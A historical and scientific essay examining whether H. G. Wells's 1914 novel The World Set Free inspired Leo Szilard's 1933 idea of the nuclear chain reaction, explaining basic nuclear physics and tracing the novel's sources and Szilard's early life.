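# H. G. Wells's Novel of Atomic War and Leo Szilard's Chain Reaction

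## The claim and the physics needed to judge it

In 1914 the English novelist H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic energy, now usually called nuclear energy, in which "atomic bombs" destroy the world's major cities. Leo Szilard (1898–1964), a Hungarian physicist, read it in Berlin in 1932. In the autumn of 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process that drives both nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs, and the following spring he applied for a patent on it. Writers on technology often cite the episode as a warning that helped bring about what it warned of. Recently they have also compared it to books and essays on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, which several founders of AI companies say drew them to the field.

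According to the familiar story, H. G. Wells's novel inspired Leo Szilard's work on the atomic bomb. In this account, Wells saw where the physics of his day was heading and warned of a war with atomic bombs. Szilard read the warning, and a year later, while crossing a London street, he saw how such a bomb could be made. Wells had taught him to fear the result, so he kept his patent secret. In 1939, afraid that Germany would build the bomb first, he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, which led to the American bomb project.

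Versions of the claim vary in strength. The BBC's Samira Ahmed, in *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?*, gives roughly the version above and adds Winston Churchill as another important reader of Wells. Kevin Kelly's essay *The Influence of Science Fiction on Science* goes further and places a nuclear chain reaction in the novel itself, which would leave Szilard little to invent. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces the street-crossing scene to the opening of Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), but credits Szilard's concept to a wide exchange of ideas between disciplines.

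The main dates are these:

- **1914:** Wells publishes *The World Set Free*.
- **1932:** James Chadwick discovers the neutron in Cambridge. Szilard reads Wells's novel in Berlin.
- **Autumn 1933:** Szilard, by now a refugee in London, thinks of the chain reaction.
- **Early 1934:** Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announce artificial radioactivity, which an experimenter produces by bombarding a stable element.
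- **Spring 1934:** Szilard applies for his patent.
- **December 1938:** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Germany, find barium in uranium that they have bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain it: the uranium nucleus has split.
- **2 August 1939:** Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt.
- **2 December 1942:** Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, Szilard among them, runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
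- **16 July 1945:** The United States tests an atomic bomb in New Mexico.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The order of events fits the familiar story, but it also fits other explanations. Szilard read the novel in the same year that Chadwick discovered the neutron, so the dates alone do not show which of the two led him to the idea of a chain reaction in 1933.

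### What a warning can give its reader

A reader might take three things from a warning. The first is a workable idea, an account of how to do what it warns of that is good enough to start from. The second is a sense of what it would mean if somebody did it. The third is a motive to act, or the means to do so, such as money, colleagues or influence with a government.

Someone can fear a weapon without knowing how to make it, and vice versa. A thriller about an engineered plague may leave a reader badly frightened but with no idea how to grow a virus, while a laboratory manual teaches the method without frightening the reader.

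The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, draws similar lines. He separates the danger of detailed data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from the danger of a general idea. He also treats as distinct the danger of drawing attention to a possibility people already know about, and that of describing it so vividly that it affects them in a way a dry account would not. The fission bomb is one of his examples of a dangerous idea, because the bare idea may be enough for "a suitably prepared developer" to work out the rest. This fits Wells only loosely, since Bostrom is concerned with true information that can do harm, and a bomb in a 1914 novel was not quite information. A sense of the stakes can also make a reader more cautious, as it apparently did when Szilard hid his patent.

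Each possibility would leave different evidence. If Wells gave Szilard the idea, the mechanism, or something close to it, should be in the novel. If Wells gave him a sense of the stakes, that should show in how Szilard handled the idea once he had it. A motive should show in his decision to take up nuclear physics, and means in who funded him and who listened to him. In his recollections, the 1960 typescript *England 1933*, Szilard says he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells", but also that he took the book for fiction and that it did not set him wondering whether such things could happen. Korenič Tratnik (2026), in *Between science and science fiction*, concludes that Wells shaped how Szilard saw the political and social consequences but did not influence the technical side. That is plausible, but checking it requires knowing what the technical side was.

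### Nuclei and decay

An atom is a cloud of electrons around a nucleus, which is about ten thousand times smaller across and holds nearly all the mass. The nucleus consists of protons, each with one unit of positive charge, and neutrons, which have no charge. The number of protons determines the chemical element, so any nucleus with 92 protons is uranium. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons. Physicists call these varieties isotopes and label them by the total number of protons and neutrons. Uranium-238 has 146 neutrons and uranium-235 has 143. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which later caused the bomb's builders much trouble.

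Some nuclei change without any help. A radium nucleus throws out an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) and so becomes a nucleus of a different element, two places lower in the table. Physicists call any such change of element transmutation, and the spontaneous kind radioactive decay. Every nucleus of a given isotope has the same chance of decaying in the next second, however old it is. A sample therefore loses the same fraction of itself in equal stretches of time, and the half-life T is the time it takes to lose half. After a time t, the number of nuclei left is

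N(t) = N₀ × (½)^(t/T).

Half-lives run from fractions of a second to billions of years. Wells gave the explosive in his novel a half-life of 17 days. After 17 days the bomb would burn at half its initial strength, after 34 days at a quarter, and after 170 days at about a thousandth.

Physicists knew early on that nuclei held a great deal of energy. By Einstein's equation E = mc², converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy would yield 25 billion kilowatt hours, while burning a kilogram of coal yields 8.5 kilowatt hours. Both figures come from *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project. But radioactive elements released their energy at their own rates, and before 1919 nobody had managed to speed up that release or disturb a stable nucleus.

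### Why the neutron mattered

The obvious way to change a nucleus is to hit it with a particle. In 1919 the physicist Ernest Rutherford fired alpha particles at nitrogen and turned a few of the atoms into oxygen. This is difficult because an alpha particle and a nucleus both carry positive charge, so they repel each other with a force proportional to q₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the two charges and r is the distance between them. Nitrogen has 7 protons and uranium has 92, so at the same distance a uranium nucleus repels an alpha particle about 13 times as hard. The force that holds a nucleus together could capture the particle, but it acts only at very short range, and most alpha particles never get that close.

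In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, fired protons at lithium with an energy of 0.7 MeV each (an MeV, or million electronvolts, is a convenient unit for single nuclei). A proton that entered a lithium nucleus broke it into two alpha particles, which flew off with about 17 MeV between them, roughly 24 times the proton's energy. The process would have released as much energy as it used if one proton in 24 had entered a nucleus, but so few did that the experiments always used far more energy than they released. Rutherford was right about this sort of experiment when he called it "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" in September 1933, in a *Times* report that *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024) quotes.

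A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. It passes through matter undisturbed until it runs straight into a nucleus, and it can enter even the heaviest nuclei, which repel protons and alpha particles most strongly. But there is no natural supply of free neutrons, so an experimenter has to knock them out of nuclei, for instance by firing alpha particles at beryllium. An experimenter who has to produce every neutron this way is back to Rutherford's poor and inefficient process.

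A reaction that makes its own neutrons would solve this problem. In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron sets off a reaction that releases more neutrons, and these can set off further reactions in neighbouring nuclei, so the experimenter needs to supply only the first neutron. The Smyth Report compares this to lighting a fire, where the match heats a little fuel and the burning fuel heats the rest.

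### The multiplication factor and critical mass

Whether a chain grows or dies depends on a single number, the multiplication factor k, which is the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. (Textbooks such as the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* count the neutrons in successive generations instead, which in a settled chain comes to the same thing.) If the chain starts with N₀ reactions, then after n generations it has

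Nₙ = N₀ × kⁿ.

If a chain reaction starts with a million reactions, then after 80 generations there are about 220 if k = 0.9, still a million if k is exactly 1, and two billion if k = 1.1.

That distinguishes a chain reaction from decay. The output of Wells's bomb halves every seventeen days from the moment it goes off, and a half-life does not imply that one nucleus triggers the next. Kelly is therefore wrong to find a chain reaction in the novel.

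A reaction that releases two neutrons does not necessarily have a factor of 2, because some neutrons are lost. In the report's second chapter, available online as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, Smyth lists four things that can happen to a neutron in uranium. It can escape through the surface, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause another reaction. A larger piece loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, because a sphere's surface grows as the square of its radius, while the volume in which neutrons are produced grows as the cube. Doubling the radius gives four times the surface but eight times the volume. The critical mass is the amount of material in a piece just large enough for neutron production to balance losses, and in any smaller piece the chain reaction dies out.

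In *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, the physicist B. Cameron Reed (2017) puts the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 at 52 kilograms. A sphere of that mass is about 17 centimetres across. Surrounding it with a shell that reflects neutrons back in can cut the critical mass by half or more.

None of this identifies a suitable reaction, and in 1933 nobody knew of one. Fission later proved suitable. In fission, a heavy nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two large parts. Medium-sized nuclei are bound more tightly than very heavy ones, so the fragments together weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass (a little under a thousandth of the whole) appears as energy. Fission also releases neutrons, because heavy nuclei contain a larger proportion of them than lighter stable nuclei do. Smyth gives the example of splitting uranium-238 exactly in half, which would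 produce two palladium nuclei of 119 particles each, whereas the heaviest stable palladium nucleus has 110. Real fission is less even, and the fragments lose most of their excess neutrons by turning them into protons, but a few neutrons escape immediately, an average of 2.6 for uranium-235.

A chain reaction and fission are different things, and Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction five years before fission was discovered at the end of 1938. Korenič Tratnik blurs this distinction by describing Szilard's 1934 patent as one on nuclear fission.

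### Eighty doublings

Suppose a piece of uranium-235 is large enough for a chain to grow, and let the factor be 2 for simplicity. One fission causes two, these cause four, and the tenth doubling brings 1,024. Every ten further doublings multiply the number by about a thousand, and the 80th involves 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, nuclei. Since 235 grams of uranium-235 contain 6.0 × 10²³ nuclei, that is about 470 grams. Each fission releases about 200 MeV, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so the 80th doubling alone releases about 3.9 × 10¹³ joules. A kiloton of TNT is 4.2 × 10¹² joules, which makes this about 9 kilotons.

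The earlier generations together add almost exactly the same amount, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁷⁹ is one less than 2⁸⁰. In total, about 0.94 kilograms undergoes fission and releases about 18.5 kilotons, which agrees well with Reed's figure of about 20 kilotons per kilogram.

A fission neutron travels for only about ten billionths of a second before it causes the next fission, so the whole sequence takes less than a millionth of a second. The last ten generations release 99.9 per cent of the energy. This makes a bomb hard to build, because the energy released earlier can blow the core apart before the chain finishes. By Reed's rough estimate, 66 generations in a 60-kilogram core release the energy of less than one ton of TNT, which is enough to drive the core apart at ten kilometres a second. As the core expands, more neutrons escape, the factor falls below 1 and the chain stops. The Hiroshima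 bomb fissioned only about 2 per cent of its uranium. The 0.94 kilograms in the example is likewise only the part that splits. A bare lump of that size, less than a fiftieth of the critical mass, could not sustain a chain reaction.

A factor of 2 is high, given the losses, but the exact factor matters much less than whether it exceeds 1. With a factor of 1.5, the chain reaches the same 1.2 × 10²⁴ fissions after about 137 generations instead of 80, which still takes less than two millionths of a second.

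When the factor is exactly 1, each fission causes one more, so the rate stays constant and the material gives out steady heat instead of exploding. Each watt requires about 31 billion fissions a second. Engineers run power reactors in this state, and they raise or lower the output by temporarily moving the factor slightly above or below 1. The same reaction can produce industrial power or an atomic bomb, and Szilard, by his own account, thought of both uses together.

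## The novel and its sources, 1901–1932

### Rutherford, Soddy and the energy in the atom

In 1901, the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, working at McGill University in Montreal, found that the metal thorium was steadily turning into other elements. Chemists had held for a century that elements do not change, and the idea that they could was associated with alchemy. According to Soddy's later account, Rutherford begged him not to call the process transmutation, in case their colleagues took them for alchemists.

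Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy published their explanation of radioactivity in 1902 and 1903. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), Soddy described radium as an element "undergoing spontaneous disintegration", whose rays are a by-product of its atoms breaking up. He and Rutherford also estimated that, weight for weight, a radioactive change released at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical reaction, and perhaps a million times as much. The higher figure was closer. Uranium that decays all the way to lead gives out about 700,000 times as much heat as burning the same weight of coal.

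Uranium takes billions of years to release its energy. Soddy wondered early on what would happen if someone could speed up the process, and in 1904 he told an audience of British military engineers that whoever controlled the rate would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. The idea of using atomic energy as a weapon therefore predates Wells's novel by ten years.

In 1908 Soddy gave six free public lectures, with experiments, at the University of Glasgow, and his 1909 book gives their substance. In public he mostly dwelt on the benefits. By May 1909 *Radio Activity* (1909), in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail, had reported that he expected transmutation to bring "the power to unlock the internal energy of matter", which he thought would matter far more than changing one element into another. The world would then "throb with new force", as far beyond the power people had in 1909 as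 that was beyond the resources of a savage. According to the encyclopedia entry *Soddy, Frederick*, he also saw nuclear energy as an answer to the exhaustion of natural resources. Neither he nor anyone else knew how to release it.

### Professor Rufus and the chemist Holsten

Wells wrote *The World Set Free* in 1913. In the dedication, he acknowledged that the story "owes long passages" to the eleventh chapter of Soddy's book (Wells, 1914). The clearest example is a lecture near the beginning of the novel, in which a professor named Rufus talks about radium to a packed hall in Edinburgh.

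Rufus holds up a bottle of uranium oxide containing about fourteen ounces of uranium, worth about £1. He tells his audience that its atoms hold at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. That was a fair estimate, since the modern figure for the decay of that much uranium into lead is about 270 tonnes. (Complete fission would give over a thousand tonnes, but nobody in 1913 had thought of fission.) He then asks why the uranium releases its energy so slowly instead of decaying all at once. "But we cannot hasten it", he admits, and he compares his listeners to people who had seen fire but had not learnt to make it. He ends with a vision of deserts transformed, the poles free of ice and humanity reaching for the stars, all of which Soddy had already promised.

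In one sentence Rufus also imagines the bottle releasing its energy "in one instant", which he says would blow everyone present to fragments. He is right, since 160 tons of coal is equivalent to about 1.2 kilotons of TNT. Wells therefore had the concept of a single devastating explosion, although Korenič Tratnik maintains that he and his contemporaries did not. Wells used it as a figure of speech in the lecture, but Korenič Tratnik's claim does hold for the weapons in the novel, which release their energy much more slowly.

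A chemist called Holsten finally hastens the decay. In 1933 he sets off "atomic disintegration" in a speck of bismuth, which explodes into a heavy radioactive gas. The gas decays over seven days, and after another year's work Holsten shows that the end product is gold. Some of this is good chemistry for its date. Bismuth is element 83 and gold is element 79, so losing two alpha particles would turn bismuth into gold, although the element in between would be thallium, a metal rather than a gas.

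Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, which by coincidence is the year Wells had chosen twenty years earlier for Holsten's discovery. Holsten's discovery is closer to the Joliot-Curies' artificial radioactivity than to a chain reaction, because he makes a seemingly stable element radioactive.

That evening Holsten walks through London and is frightened. He compares himself to an imbecile who has given a box of loaded revolvers to a nursery. He thinks vaguely that he ought not to publish, and that some secret association of wise men should keep the work until the world is ready for it. But he talks himself out of the idea, writing in his diary that if he burnt his papers, "some other man would be doing this" within twenty years. He publishes, as he always has, and a businessman named Dass bases a patent on the work.

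### Engines, unemployment and war

Turning Holsten's experiment into a machine takes twenty years. The first atomic engine goes into power stations in 1953, and a second type, the Dass-Tata, soon drives cars and aircraft for a penny per thirty-seven miles. By the autumn of 1954 industry worldwide is replacing its machinery. Patent companies pay dividends of five or six hundred per cent.

Atomic engines ruin everyone who lives by the old sources of power. Coal mines face closure, and millions of miners and steelworkers lose their jobs. The engines also produce gold as waste, so the metal behind the world's currencies loses its value. In 1955 the American suicide rate reaches four times the previous record. Wells tells part of this through the memoirs of Frederick Barnet, a rich young man whose father loses everything and kills himself. In London, Barnet passes a building site where the men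 are on strike against an atomic riveter that would halve their number. He watches a silent march of the unemployed, whom the new machines have "scrapped" as the motor car scrapped the horse. Barnet had always supposed that somebody was looking after things, and he is amazed to find that nobody is. Governments had not even tried to work out what cheap energy would do.

Events in the story put the outbreak of war in the summer of 1958, with the first atomic raid on the night of 2 July, and the peace conference in June 1959. The preface Wells added in 1921 dates the war to 1956, and many summaries follow it, but in the story that is the year of the financial crash and of a lawsuit over the Dass patents. Barnet joins the army about two years after his last holiday as a rich man. The French ambassador Leblanc, who starts campaigning for peace as soon as the first capitals fall, meets only smiles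 in 1958 and finds eager listeners by the spring of 1959. Wells was careless with dates in general, and at one point he has thirty thousand atomic aeroplanes built in France in 1943, ten years before the first atomic engine.

The war begins when the Central European powers attack a Slav confederacy and France and Britain come to its aid. Central European aircraft destroy the Allied headquarters in Paris with atomic bombs. A French airman laughs when he hears the news, then takes off for Berlin before dawn with one companion and three atomic bombs. The bombs are black spheres two feet across, with handles. The companion starts each one by biting through a small celluloid stud. He drops the first two over the side, but the third explodes in his arms.

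Other bombs breach the Dutch dykes and drown much of Holland. The war spreads because each power attacks "in order to use their bombs first". China and Japan destroy Moscow, the United States attacks Japan, and small bands of fanatics also get hold of the apparatus. By the end, bombs have struck more than two hundred cities and military centres, among them Chicago, Tokyo and the eastern half of London.

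Leblanc persuades ninety-three rulers, politicians, scientists and journalists to meet in a mountain meadow above Brissago, on Lake Maggiore. The young English king, Egbert, gives up his crown, the others follow, and by evening they have proclaimed a world republic. They then set out to take control of "every atom of Carolinum", the explosive in the bombs, and of every plant that makes it. Only the king of the Balkans holds out. He hides some bombs, sends a plane to destroy the conference, and dies in a barn while trying to move the rest under a load of hay.

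The remaining third of the book describes a utopia. The world government feeds everyone, adopts a simplified English as the common language and backs its money with units of energy. Fewer than one person in a hundred produces food, and most people are artists of some kind.

### How the bombs work

Wells's bomb is a lump of Carolinum, a fictional artificial element, coated with another invented substance, the "inducive", inside an airtight case. Biting off a stud lets in air, which oxidises the inducive and makes it active. The active inducive starts radioactive decay in the outer layer of the Carolinum. That decay releases fresh inducive, which acts on the next layer, and within a few minutes the whole bomb is blazing. It melts its way into the ground and becomes a small volcano.

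A process that releases more of the agent that started it resembles a chain reaction, so this passage supports Kevin Kelly, who finds one in the novel, even though the 17-day half-life counts against him. But the inducive only activates the Carolinum atoms. Each atom then decays in its own time, and half are still undecayed after 17 days, whereas in a real chain reaction the fissions themselves trigger further fissions.

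The inducive is also a chemical paint rather than a particle that flies from one nucleus into another. Wells was writing eighteen years before the discovery of the neutron. He has no concept of counting how many new decays each decay sets off, so his bomb has no multiplication factor or critical mass. Before the war, the makers test Carolinum only in "almost infinitesimal quantities" inside steel chambers, and it evidently works. A speck of uranium-235 would not work, because nearly all its neutrons would escape.

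A rough calculation shows how much the missing speed matters. Assume that Carolinum holds as much energy per kilogram as Rufus claims for uranium, and that a bomb contains 50 kilograms of it, about as much as a strong man could heave out of an aeroplane. (A solid two-foot ball of anything as dense as lead would weigh more than a tonne.) The total energy E is then about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 150 kilotons of TNT, some ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. But a substance with half-life T releases its energy at an initial rate of

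P = E × 0.693 / T,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With T at 17 days, or about 1.5 million seconds, P comes to roughly 300 million watts. In its first second the bomb would release as much energy as 70 kilograms of TNT. That is a terrible fire for anyone nearby, and it would go on for weeks, but it would not flatten a city at a blow.

The same formula also contradicts Wells's narrator, who reports decades later that some craters are still erupting. After 170 days, when the strength has fallen to a thousandth, the bomb would still give off about 300 kilowatts. After a year it would give off about 100 watts, the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. Wells seems to have liked the idea that decay never quite reaches zero and forgotten how quickly the output becomes tiny.

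Wells was more accurate about what the bombs leave behind. Contaminated vapour drifts for miles and kills the people it overtakes, radiation damages the skin of those who go too near, and governments have to fence off circles about twenty miles across. These effects resemble fallout, and they are the part of the weapon that follows most directly from what Soddy knew.

Korenič Tratnik traces the chain reaction further back, to Soddy himself, because Soddy wrote about "induced radioactivity". In 1909 physicists used that phrase for the way objects near radium seem to become radioactive. Radium gives off a radioactive gas, and when the gas atoms decay they leave a thin radioactive film on whatever is nearby. The object's own atoms don't change. Soddy contributed to the novel's bomb the size of the store of energy and the idea that someone might learn to release it. Wells made up the rest, and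 a physicist who wanted to build the bomb would have learnt from him only that it might be possible.

### What Wells was warning about

Wells called the book one of three "fantasias of possibility", and in the 1921 preface he stated its thesis, that science had advanced so far that "separate sovereign states and separate sovereign empires are no longer possible", and that carrying on with them risked destroying the human race. Wells was warning about the sovereign state, and he never suggests that people should leave the atom alone. Holsten's doubts last one evening, and the world republic, once it is running, employs a thousand researchers for every one before.

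It is harder to say that Wells feared the war itself, because so much good comes of it in the novel. Marcus Karenin, the dying sage who speaks for the new order in the last chapter, compares the old world to a sick body and says of the bombs, "I suppose they were necessary." Elsewhere he says that they "burnt our way to freedom". When a visitor asks how much of London is still standing, he replies that the hole in the east of the city "scarcely matters", because that was a poor district much like the others.

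In *The Intellectuals and the Masses* (1992), the critic John Carey argues that Wells's imagination kept returning to ways of getting rid of surplus people. Karenin's remark about the East End fits the charge uncomfortably well. Others read the novel more kindly. The BBC's Samira Ahmed presents it as a warning, and Korenič Tratnik calls it prophetic about politics as well as weapons, citing the panic in which each country rushes to strike first and how easily anyone can get a bomb. Those pages are frightening, as Wells clearly meant them to be, and Barnet, floating among the drowned cattle of Holland, does not know that a utopia will follow.

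Wells is not entirely consistent about whether the bombs were necessary. In the fourth chapter the narrator remarks that a slower conference would still have reformed the world without them, and that they only dramatised a problem already there. If so, the bombs killed millions of people only to bring the reform about sooner. A young economist in the last chapter argues the opposite, that without atomic energy the old world would have used up its coal and forests and collapsed for good. Karenin insists that someone would have made the discovery anyway. "If there had been no Holsten there would have been some similar man," he tells the economist, which is nearly what Holsten wrote in his diary.

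The novel's weakest point is its remedy for war, a world state to which the kings submit at a picnic. George Orwell attacked this habit of thought in his essay *Wells, Hitler and the World State* (1941), though he had Wells's later journalism in mind and not this novel. Orwell saw no use in showing that a world state was desirable when none of the great military powers would consider submitting to one. In his 1921 preface, written after the First World War, Wells admitted that he had supposed "a sort of epidemic of sanity" among rulers. The war had instead led to the League of Nations, which he thought feeble. He wondered whether the disaster had been too small or too slow to shock rulers into change, which suggests that he still half believed such a shock could work.

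Wells was no surer of the physics. He explained that he had set the war so far in the future partly to give the chemist time to release atomic energy. He added that 1956 "or for that matter 2056" might be early enough for that, which meant it could be more than a century away.

### Atomic weapons in other books

Other novelists wrote about the energy of matter before Wells. In *The Crack of Doom* (1895) the Irish writer Robert Cromie had a villain claim that one grain of matter held enough energy to lift a hundred thousand tons nearly two miles. His figure is within a factor of two of the one given by Einstein's equation, published ten years later. Korenič Tratnik notes that George Griffith's *The Lord of Labour* (1911) has explosives made from radium and helium, but credits Wells with the term "atomic bomb". Wells also did more than the others to work out what such a weapon would do to governments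 and ordinary people.

The American lawyer Arthur Train and the physicist Robert Williams Wood published *The Man Who Rocked the Earth* in 1915. In it, a mysterious scientist who signs himself Pax has mastered atomic energy and uses a flying machine and a destructive ray to make the warring nations of Europe stop fighting. Like Wells's novel, the story rests on the hope that a weapon might be dreadful enough to end war, but here a single well-meaning man controls the weapon.

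The Czech writer Karel Čapek was more doubtful. In *Krakatit* (1924), an engineer named Prokop, who believes that all matter is explosive if one knows how to treat it, invents an enormously powerful explosive and names it after the volcano Krakatoa. Governments and conspirators try to get the formula from him through bribery, flattery or bullying, and he spends most of the novel trying not to give it up. The invention does not lead to a world republic. Of these books, Čapek's deals most directly with what an inventor should do when he has made something he does not want others to have.

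Winston Churchill brought the subject to a different kind of reader in two essays. In *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* (1924) he wondered whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day have the force of a thousand tons of cordite and destroy a township at a stroke, though he did not say that it would be atomic. In *Fifty Years Hence* (1931) he wrote about nuclear energy, claiming that if the hydrogen in a pound of water could be made to combine into helium, it would drive a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. His sum is right, since the reaction would release about 3.2 × 10¹³ joules and the engine would need about 2.4 × 10¹³.

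It is hard to say how much of this came from Wells, though Churchill's general debt to him is well documented. Churchill had read Wells eagerly since at least 1901, when the two men began to correspond. In 1906 he told Wells that he owed him a great debt, and the historian Richard Toye has shown that a speech Churchill gave in Glasgow a few days later closely followed Wells's ideas on social reform. After the First World War, Churchill acknowledged that Wells had described something like the tank before anyone built one.

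Churchill's friend Frederick Lindemann, professor of physics at Oxford, is a more direct source for the two essays. He supplied Churchill with scientific material, and the calculation about the pound of water looks much more like his work than anything in a novel. The orange-sized bomb does not come straight from Wells either, since it explodes all at once and Wells's bombs burn for months. Graham Farmelo's history *Churchill's Bomb* (2013) gives both Wells and Lindemann a part in Churchill's nuclear education. Wells probably helped make the subject seem worth a politician's time, and Lindemann told Churchill what physicists thought.

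In 1931, scientists held much the same view of atomic energy that Rufus had given his audience in the novel. Churchill wrote in the *Strand Magazine* that December that the energy was there, and that scientists lacked "the match to set the bonfire alight". Chadwick announced the discovery of the neutron in February 1932.

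## Szilard's reading of Wells and the idea of autumn 1933

### Szilard in Berlin

Leo Szilard was 34 when he read *The World Set Free*, and he had never worked on the atomic nucleus. He came from a middle-class Jewish family in Budapest and was studying engineering there when the Austro-Hungarian army called him up. In 1918 he was hospitalized with Spanish influenza shortly before his regiment went into fighting that few of its men survived. In 1919 nationalist students turned him away from the steps of the technical university because he was Jewish, and at the end of that year he left for Berlin.

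Szilard soon grew bored with engineering and moved to physics at the University of Berlin, where Albert Einstein, Max Planck and Max von Laue taught. His biographer William Lanouette says in an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview (*William Lanouette's Interview*, 2014) that the 22-year-old Szilard told Planck he wanted only the facts of physics and would make up the theories himself. He took his doctorate in 1922 and became a close friend of Einstein.

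Szilard published little. Max Perutz, a molecular biologist who reviewed Lanouette's biography for The New York Review of Books, counts only two major scientific papers in Szilard's career, both from his Berlin years. One showed how gaining information about a system can reduce its entropy, a measure of disorder, and so anticipated information theory by about twenty years. Szilard preferred to file patents, describing how a device could work and usually leaving others to build it. He applied for patents on a linear accelerator in 1928 and a cyclotron in 1929, both machines for speeding up charged particles, and he and Einstein patented a pump for liquid metals. He never tested either accelerator, and Ernest Lawrence won a Nobel Prize for the cyclotron.

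Szilard's other great interest was politics. At ten he had read *The Tragedy of Man*, a Hungarian epic poem by Imre Madách in which the earth cools until only a few Eskimos are left, though a little hope remains. Lanouette thinks the poem gave Szilard a lifelong belief that it was his job to save the world. By the mid-1920s, on Lanouette's dating, he was planning what he called *der Bund*, a league of the brightest people from several countries, who would be educated together and then advise governments in trouble.

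### London, 1929

In 1928 Wells published *The Open Conspiracy*, a political tract in which scientifically minded industrialists and financiers openly work together to set up a world republic. Szilard read it in Berlin that year. According to Powell's *Moonshine*, an online excerpt from the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, he traveled to London in 1929, met Wells, and bid for the Central European rights to his books. The bid failed, but Szilard kept using the phrase "open conspiracy" for the rest of his life.

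If Lanouette has the date of the *Bund* right, Szilard already had a scheme much like Wells's before he read Wells's tract. He found an ally in Wells and a better name for his idea. The tract influenced his politics and helps to explain why he went on to read an old novel of Wells's, but it contained no guidance on nuclear physics.

Rhodes writes that when Szilard met Wells in 1929, he "would certainly have discussed much more than publishing rights", which is a reasonable guess. Lanouette goes further and tells his interviewer that the meeting first set Szilard thinking about atomic energy and atomic bombs. Szilard does not mention the meeting when he explains how he came to the idea of the chain reaction, and his account of 1932 makes Lanouette's claim hard to believe.

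### Reading the novel

Szilard left two accounts of what happened, both from about 1960. One is less than a page long. He dictated the other, which is much longer, and the typist put question marks beside names that were hard to make out.

In the long account, Szilard says that in the summer of 1933 he was thinking of giving up physics for biology. The physiologist A. V. Hill had offered to find him a post as a demonstrator. Szilard knew no physiology, but Hill thought he could read up each lesson the day before he taught it. "And now I must tell you why I did not make this switch", Szilard says, and he begins the explanation with *The World Set Free*.

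Szilard summarises the plot as far as the destruction of the world's major cities, and calls the book "exceedingly vivid and realistic" up to that point. After that, he says, it becomes "a little, shall I say, utopian". It made "a very great impression" on him, but he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction", and it did not start him thinking about whether such things could happen. He explains that he had not been working in nuclear physics. In the short account he likewise says it had not occurred to him that he was reading a prophecy that might come true.

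Szilard's denial that the novel inspired him makes a less striking story, but it is not entirely disinterested, because it leaves him with full credit for the idea. The denial is more credible because he makes it in both accounts and because it fits the book, which, as the previous section showed, contained no mechanism for a physicist to use.

Szilard was in the United States from Christmas Day 1931 until 4 May 1932, so if he read the novel in Berlin in 1932, as he says, he read it after Chadwick had announced the neutron in February. By then scientific journals had described the particle that Wells's bomb lacked, but Szilard still regarded the book as fiction.

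### The conversation with Otto Mandl

Right after his remarks on the novel, Szilard describes another conversation from 1932, with Otto Mandl, an Austrian who had grown rich in England as a timber merchant. Mandl had discovered Wells before anyone had translated him into German, gone to see him and secured the exclusive German rights, which may be why Szilard's own bid failed. By 1932 something had gone wrong with the timber business, and Mandl was back in Berlin.

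Mandl said he knew how to save mankind from a series of wars that could destroy it. He argued that people have a heroic streak, that a happy, idyllic life does not satisfy them, and that they need to fight and face danger. He said humanity should therefore launch an effort to leave the earth, which would use up the energies that go into war. Szilard replied that the idea was new to him and that he did not know whether he agreed. If he came to agree and wanted to help, he said, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people beyond the solar system.

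Several retellings put Wells in Mandl's place, though Wells was not there. Lanouette, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, has Wells and Szilard discussing atomic energy for space travel at one of their early meetings. Korenič Tratnik traces Szilard's interest in travel between the stars to the 1929 meeting with Wells, but cites the pages of Szilard's published recollections where the talk with Mandl appears. The mistake is easy to make because Mandl represented Wells in Germany and Szilard tells the two stories together. The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* names Mandl correctly, but claims that Szilard had been thinking for some time about atomic power for spaceships. Szilard says he gave no more thought to the conversation, or to Wells's book, until he was in London in the autumn of 1933.

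The correction matters because a conversation with Wells would link the novelist to the chain reaction much more directly than a novel Szilard took for fiction. It also matters that Szilard brought up atomic energy, while Mandl wanted heroism. Szilard may have had Wells in mind, since Professor Rufus in the novel also promises his audience the stars. But he does not say whether he had read the book by then, and any physicist in 1932 knew that the nucleus held a vast store of energy.

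### Rutherford at Leicester

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Szilard kept two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin and took a nearly empty train to Vienna at the end of March. The next day the same train was full, and Nazi guards stopped it at the frontier and questioned the passengers. Szilard concluded that to succeed in this world "you just have to be one day earlier than most people". He went on to London, where he helped to set up the Academic Assistance Council, which found posts for scholars driven out of German universities. By the end of the summer the work was running without him. He recalled that practically every refugee had a position except him. He was living in a hotel in Bloomsbury and had plenty of time to think.

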